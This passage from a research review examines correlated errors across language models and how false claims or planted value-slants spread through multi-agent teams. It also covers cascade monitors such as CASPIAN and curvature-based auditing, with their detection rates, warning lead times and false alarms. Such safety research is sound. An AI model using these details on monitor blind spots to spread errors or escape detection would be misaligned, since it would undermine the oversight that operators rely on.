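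Chen avoided this by estimating the correlation between the hidden scores, called the tetrachoric correlation. For the mathematics problems it was 0.78, while the ordinary correlation was 0.53. Using the ordinary correlation in its place made the predicted rate of total failure about 13 times too low. But the tetrachoric correlation depends on an assumption about how the hidden scores are distributed, and it doesn't supply the missing failures.

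### Tests that make failures common

An operator can get more data by giving every system the same difficult questions at regular intervals. If two systems each fail on 10% of the questions and the correlation between their failures is 0.3, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.05 with 1,000 questions and 0.015 with 10,000. A rise to 0.4 would be clear with the larger set. Reusing the questions makes comparisons between dates more precise, but developers may train on any that become public, which could change the correlations.

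Graded scores give more information per question than right-or-wrong marks. When a model estimates a quantity, even a small error is informative, as a small share return is. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two answers from the same model and 0.59 for answers from different models, so 30 answers from different models held only as much information as 1.65 independent ones. To check whether a faulty answer key had produced this pattern, the study flagged the 5.5% of questions whose listed answers might be wrong. Removing them changed the models' average shared error by about 5%.

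Running a model repeatedly helps separate its lasting tendencies from chance variation in its answers. If two answers by the same model have a correlation of 0.91, the remaining variation is chance, which weakens the model's correlations with other models. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.59 between two models by 0.91 gives a correlation of about 0.65 between their lasting tendencies. More randomness can also make copies of a model answer less alike even when what they rely on hasn't changed. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls randomness from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54. A monitor that did not hold this setting fixed might report that a fleet had become more diverse when only the randomness had changed.

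These remedies all need known answers, which are usually unavailable in everyday use. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute that uses contradictions. An operator could ask two models whether an invoice is for more than £100 and, separately, whether it is for £100 or less. A model that says yes to both questions must be wrong on one of them. If both models do this, they have made the same error, and the operator can tell without looking at the invoice. In tests on 15 open-weight models, with a correction for their tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It misses every case in which both models are wrong but consistent.

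Repeated tests with enough questions could provide something like daily stock returns for AI systems. The studies of correlated errors described here compared models, prompts and training methods, but they did not track the same AI systems from month to month to see whether their correlations rose before a joint failure. Such a rise would be the direct counterpart of JPMorgan's rise in 2006.

### Do correlations on tests carry over to failures in use?

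Difficult test questions are useful only if models that fail together on them also fail together in real use. There is some evidence for this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts by measuring how well one response helps to compress another. Pairs whose responses had less structure in common were less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The relationship was in the same direction on all ten after controlling for the models' accuracy and the similarity of what they said. But the average correlation was only −0.22, so the measure leaves most of the differences between pairs unexplained.

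Other results suggest that much of the pattern is specific to each test. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those that two models both accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of data it had trained on and about 0.65 on new datasets. Chen gave models the same 79 science questions in two formats. With multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 questions. Most work that deployed models do is more like writing answers than choosing them, so a multiple-choice test may make a fleet seem much safer than it is.

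Changing suppliers can also lower a measured correlation without preventing many failures. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the correlation on one measure was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and on a second measure it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered at least as much as the correlation between their errors.

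Rare failures are the hardest to predict from tests. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe models that are accurate overall but all fail on a small group of people missing from their common training data. Suppose the group makes up 0.1% of cases. A training sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of including nobody from the group, and so does a test of the same size. If the test includes nobody from the group, the models' errors could show little correlation on it even though the models would all reject the same qualified applicants from that group.

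Testing models' answers cannot reveal that they depend on the same infrastructure. Two models may make completely different mistakes and still go down together because they run in one data centre. An hourly status log could reveal this, but it has the same shortage of failures. A year's log has 8,760 entries. If two vendors each have about ten short outages a year, and three of these coincide, the data are almost the same as in the earlier example of 10,000 tasks. Estimating the link as precisely as a correlation between two stocks would take about 20 years of records, and neither vendor is likely to keep the same data centres for that long.

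## Has centrality picked out the damaging systems when it was tested on AI?

In small teams of AI agents, errors that start at a hub have spread much further than errors that start at an outlying agent. This is the best evidence so far that centrality can identify damaging AI systems, but it comes from star-shaped teams, where the same agent ranks highest on every standard centrality measure. In other networks, an agent's position has explained much less. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether centrality rises before AI systems fail.

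### Managers and workers in teams of four

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, modelled how a false claim spreads through a team of language-model agents. In each round, an agent may accept the claim from any agent whose output it reads, with probability β for each one that already holds it. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ. Let s be the list of the agents' chances of holding the claim, and let A record who reads whom. While those chances are small,

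s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

When this multiplication is repeated many times, the principal eigenvector of A, the one with the largest eigenvalue λ, dominates the result. The model therefore predicts that the worst starting point is the agent with the largest entry in that eigenvector, meaning the highest eigenvector centrality.

Xie and colleagues tested this on CrewAI and LangGraph, two software frameworks for building agent teams. Each team was a star, with a manager in the middle and three workers around it:

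| Framework | Spread when the error starts at the manager | Spread when it starts at a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |

Errors that started with the manager did more damage in both, as the model predicts, but the gap was larger than the eigenvector suggests. In a star with three leaves, λ is √3, so the hub's entry is only about 1.7 times a leaf's. The managers probably rejected most of the workers' errors, while the workers followed the managers' instructions. The model doesn't account for this difference because it uses the same β in both directions.

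The test also can't show that eigenvector centrality is better than counting links, because both pick out the manager. Xie and colleagues also ran chains and meshes, but eigenvector centrality isn't useful for either. In a mesh, every agent reads every other, so they all have the same centrality. In a one-way chain, λ is zero, so βλ can't exceed δ, which the model requires for a claim to grow in the early rounds. Yet when the researchers tracked a harmless codeword through a chain of five agents, it reached about 92% of them. A claim can do damage in a chain without multiplying, because each agent only has to pass it to the next.

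The damage also varied widely between teams with the same shape. In later runs, the final spread was 42% in CrewAI, with a fitted β of 0.22, and 99.7% in LangGraph, with a fitted β of 0.47. In a further LangGraph test, a filter that checked claims passed between agents cut the final spread from 80% to 18%, or to 4% on its strictest setting. The filter left every link in place, so the manager's centrality did not change. An operator could use centrality to decide which agent to check first, but not to estimate how much harm to expect.

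### The first agent in a chain

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. As in the refund chain, betweenness and degree would both have ranked the executor first, because it is in the middle. Katz centrality ranks the planner first if it counts the paths leading out from each agent.

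In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) found something similar in a pipeline that wrote opinion pieces. They told only the planner to favour a particular value, such as detachment from worldly concerns. Another model then rated how strongly the text endorsed that value, on a scale from 1 to 7. The planner's outline scored 7.00, and the two later agents preserved almost all of the slant, with the finished piece scoring 6.89. Without the instruction, both the outline and the finished piece scored 3.00.

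### A graph formula that explained 12%

*ValueFlow* also tested a wider range of networks, including trees, stars, meshes and layered designs. Liu and colleagues pushed one agent's answers towards or away from a value, then measured how far the final agents' answers moved as a fraction of the push. They compared the results with a simple formula:

predicted effect = cR / (1 + d)

Here c is how closely an agent's answers follow those of its peers, R is the share of final agents that the pushed agent can reach, and d is the number of agents it reads. The formula divides by 1 + d because an agent that reads many others should give less weight to any one influence.

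Across 144 combinations of value, network and starting position, the correlation between the formula and the measured effect was 0.34, so the formula explained about 12% of the variation. The correlation was 0.67 in the mesh, 0.52 in the chain and −0.23 in the star.

The result for the star seems to contradict the CrewAI and LangGraph tests, but this may be because the formula lowers the score of any agent that reads many others, as the hub of a star usually does. Liu and colleagues report that pushes at central agents generally had stronger effects than pushes at the edge. They attribute the unexplained 88% to the way language models interact. Some of it could equally be due to noise or to a formula that is too crude, in which case a better graph measure might explain more. The 144 combinations also cover only six values, so they amount to fewer than 144 independent data points.

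The formula doesn't test position alone either, because c comes from measuring the agents. All the network tests used one small model, Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues compared five models, but only as single agents, and the average c ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B. An operator might therefore reduce the damage from a badly placed agent by changing the models that read its output, without changing any links.

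A ranking may also depend on which outputs matter. In a related set of 60 combinations, the worst-affected final agent moved on average 2.4 times as far as the average final agent, so a starting point that looks harmless on average can still badly distort one output.

### What the links leave out

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated networks of 1,000 agents, all running the small model mistral:7b. Each agent saw a political post, learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared it, and decided whether to share it too. The researchers asked a single agent 200 times for each combination of m and k, where m is how many of the k accounts it follows have shared the post. This gave f(m,k), the chance of sharing at one decision.

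An agent's chance of sharing a post depended on both how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. An agent that followed 20 accounts reached a 50% chance of sharing when about 6 of them had shared the post, while one that followed 152 needed 12 to 18. In Gai and Kapadia's model, by contrast, all banks fail once the same fraction of their contacts has failed.

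An agent decides again whenever another of its contacts shares the post. Its total chance of sharing after m contacts have done so is

1 − (1 − f(1,k)) (1 − f(2,k)) … (1 − f(m,k))

Three successive chances of 20%, for example, give a combined chance of 49%. When Baumann and Starnini put this combined chance into a standard theory of cascades, the theory closely predicted how far posts spread in the full simulations.

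Giving every agent the same average response to a given fraction of contacts made the predictions much worse. In a network with strong hubs, the predicted share of agents reached was then wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average, depending on the post. It was usually too high, but for a post about gun rights in a sparse network it was too low by up to 50 points.

A map of the links is not enough to correct this error. On the same network, the error was about twice as large for some posts as for others, although the agents' number of contacts affected their responses to those posts about equally strongly. An operator who knows every link could therefore still badly misjudge a cascade without measuring how agents in different positions respond. The cascades started from randomly chosen agents, so the study did not test whether hubs are worse starting points. Agents that check facts or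 carry out tasks may also respond differently from agents deciding whether to share a post.

### Can a network be both accurate and safe?

Removing links slows the spread of errors, but it also leaves agents with fewer opinions to compare. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, worked out when a network can meet both needs. In their model, an error multiplies if

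qτλ > 1

where q is the chance that an exposed agent adopts the error, τ is how much exposure each link carries before the sender corrects itself, and λ is again the largest eigenvalue. For accuracy, each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, so it needs some minimum number of neighbours, k*. If every agent has k links, λ equals k, and the network is both accurate and safe when

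k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

If 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and the target is 90% accuracy, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, the upper limit is 25, so 16 to 24 neighbours would work. With q = 2/3, the limit drops to 12.5 and no network meets both requirements.

Niu and colleagues also proved that, among networks that meet the accuracy target, λ is lowest when every agent has exactly k* links, if such a network exists. The safest design therefore has no hub. But if each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, adding links weakens each one, and the threshold is the same for every network.

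The claim that more links improve accuracy assumes that agents make independent mistakes, but the prediction-market experiment showed that copies of one model don't. Extra links between copies would give errors more routes to spread while adding hardly any accuracy, so there might be no safe range.

Niu and colleagues tested how errors spread among six agents running grok-4.3. The average number of neighbours that adopted an error directly from its source rose from 0.67 with two links per agent to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. These results follow almost entirely from the design. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own information and the false report were, and set those values so that a third of agents should believe the false report. The agents decided as expected in all 420 cases, so the averages are a third of two, four and five. Every agent in a given network had the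 same number of links, so the experiment tested density, not centrality.

### Simulated vendors with the answer built in

Experiments on agent teams say little about vendors that serve whole industries. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulated 60 AI vendors and 220 banks, and tried to identify the vendors whose compromise would set off a cascade among the banks. All the data were synthetic. These are the AUROC scores for different ways of ranking the vendors:

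| Ranking based on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Fixed vendor attributes | 0.703 |
| Network exposure to the largest banks | 0.744 |
| Simulated compromise of each vendor | 0.786 |
| Full model without network features | 0.797 |
| Full model | 0.817 |

Network exposure was clearly better than guessing, but the way Leytes generated the data makes this almost inevitable. Each vendor has a criticality score c, and banks are more likely to connect to vendors with a high score. The paper's formula for whether an incident causes a cascade uses the same score:

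log-odds of a cascade = −2.6 + 3.4 × severity + 0.045c + 0.021 × days to patch

At average severity and patching time, raising c from 10 to 100 increases the chance of a cascade from about 29% to 96%. The formula doesn't include any links between vendors and banks. A vendor's number of customers can predict the outcome only because criticality determines both, so network exposure would score well even if the network had no effect on the damage.

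Elsewhere, the paper describes the outcomes as coming from simulated cascades. Those cascades would run over the same links, which would also favour network measures. But if so, simulating each vendor's compromise should have ranked the vendors almost perfectly, and it scored only 0.786. Leytes acknowledges that using one simulator for both the shocks and the outcomes biases the results upwards.

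Network features added only 0.020 to the full model's score. If 12 of the 60 vendors were dangerous, they would form 576 pairs with the safe vendors, and a gain of 0.020 would mean ranking about 12 more of those pairs correctly. When Leytes generated a new set of vendors and banks from the same rules, the full model's score fell by more than 0.020, to 0.791.

Leytes calls the model an early-warning system, but says it is meant to find vendors whose compromise would be systemic, not to predict an attack, so even a perfect score would only identify those vendors.

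### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Real outages avoid the problem of built-in answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had an outage in its Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 that lasted about 14 and a half hours, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025). According to InfoQ (2025), a hidden defect in the software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, triggered the outage. Most AWS services in the region had problems, including the one that launches new servers, which relies on DynamoDB. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began to have connection errors almost three hours after DynamoDB's errors ended. The outage therefore seems to have combined a common cause with a cascade.

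DynamoDB had been a central component for at least ten years before the 2025 failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier failure in the same region that also disrupted services that depend on the database. Darrow (2015), in *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers*, reports that Netflix was among the customers with problems. A dependency map from 2015 could have correctly marked DynamoDB as a component whose failure would do widespread damage. It would not have helped predict when DynamoDB would fail, because an alarm based on high centrality could have sounded for the whole decade. A recent rise in centrality is also unlikely to explain the 2025 failure, because a defect already in the software triggered it.

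A customer mapping its dependencies would probably have listed DynamoDB, but not the software that manages DynamoDB's addresses. A defect in that software started the outage, and the software would have no centrality score on a map that left it out.

The AWS outage is also only indirect evidence about AI, because the services that heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) names are Amazon's video and music streaming and the messaging app Signal. The Anthropic outage of 29 July 2026 affected AI applications, and Anthropic was already a supplier to both Copilot and Cursor. But Copilot lost little because it also had other models, and a count of Anthropic's customers would not have shown that in advance.

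Well-documented outages are a biased sample. AWS commits to publishing summaries of incidents with broad and significant customer impact, so the failure of a minor component seldom gets one. A review of such reports will therefore nearly always find a central component. A fair test would record every component's centrality in advance and then include every failure, however small.

### Network measures that change during a failure

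No study appears to have tracked the centrality of AI systems before failures, as the 2017 study did for JPMorgan. Two papers from 2026 come closest, tracking other network measures turn by turn as agents work together.

Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026), in *CASPIAN*, estimate after every turn how much each agent's activity helps to predict what another agent does next. This resembles the Granger causality that Billio and colleagues used for banks. From the resulting table of influences they calculate the two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. The gap between them is

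g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁

A shrinking gap means influence no longer follows one dominant pattern. The monitor flags a possible cascade when total influence grows, the dominant pattern strengthens and the gap shrinks in the same turn. It then checks for further signs, such as influence spreading through agents' shared memory and tools as well as their messages.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested the monitor on 727 scenarios in four agent frameworks, mostly with GPT-5.4. Its AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.96, and it caught 63% to 83% of attacks within five turns of their start. That may be early enough to limit the damage, but it isn't advance warning. Before an attack began, runs in which it later succeeded looked almost the same as those in which it failed.

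Centrality was more useful for finding the source of a cascade. The method selects the agent with the strongest total outgoing influence (a weighted form of degree) at the start of the cascade. In one set of tests in the AutoGen framework, this was the correct agent 86% of the time.

More than three-quarters of the scenarios were attacks, so false alarms seem less of a problem than they would be in everyday use. In AutoGen, the monitor caught 87% of attacks when set to raise a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs. At that setting, if only one run in 1,000 were under attack, fewer than 2% of the monitor's alarms would be real.

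Luo, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution*, used curvature, a measure of the links between agents, to monitor teams of 12 to 15 agents. Curvature is positive when two linked agents interact with mostly the same other agents, and negative when their link bridges separate groups. In runs with an attack, a monitor based on curvature alone raised the alarm an average of 7.4 rounds before the first openly harmful message, compared with 5.8 rounds for a monitor that read only the messages and 10.2 for one that used both.

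The lead was much shorter when failures came from ordinary problems, such as limited memory and delayed responses, rather than from an attacker. Curvature gave 1.2 rounds of warning and the combined monitor gave 3.4. It is unclear what these figures measure, because Luo and colleagues count the lead from the first explicit violation but also report that these runs had no explicit violations.

Curvature alone also raised false alarms in 32% of healthy periods with high curvature, because agents cooperating well can produce the same pattern as agents spreading an error. Combining curvature with the content of the messages reduced the false alarm rate to 7%.
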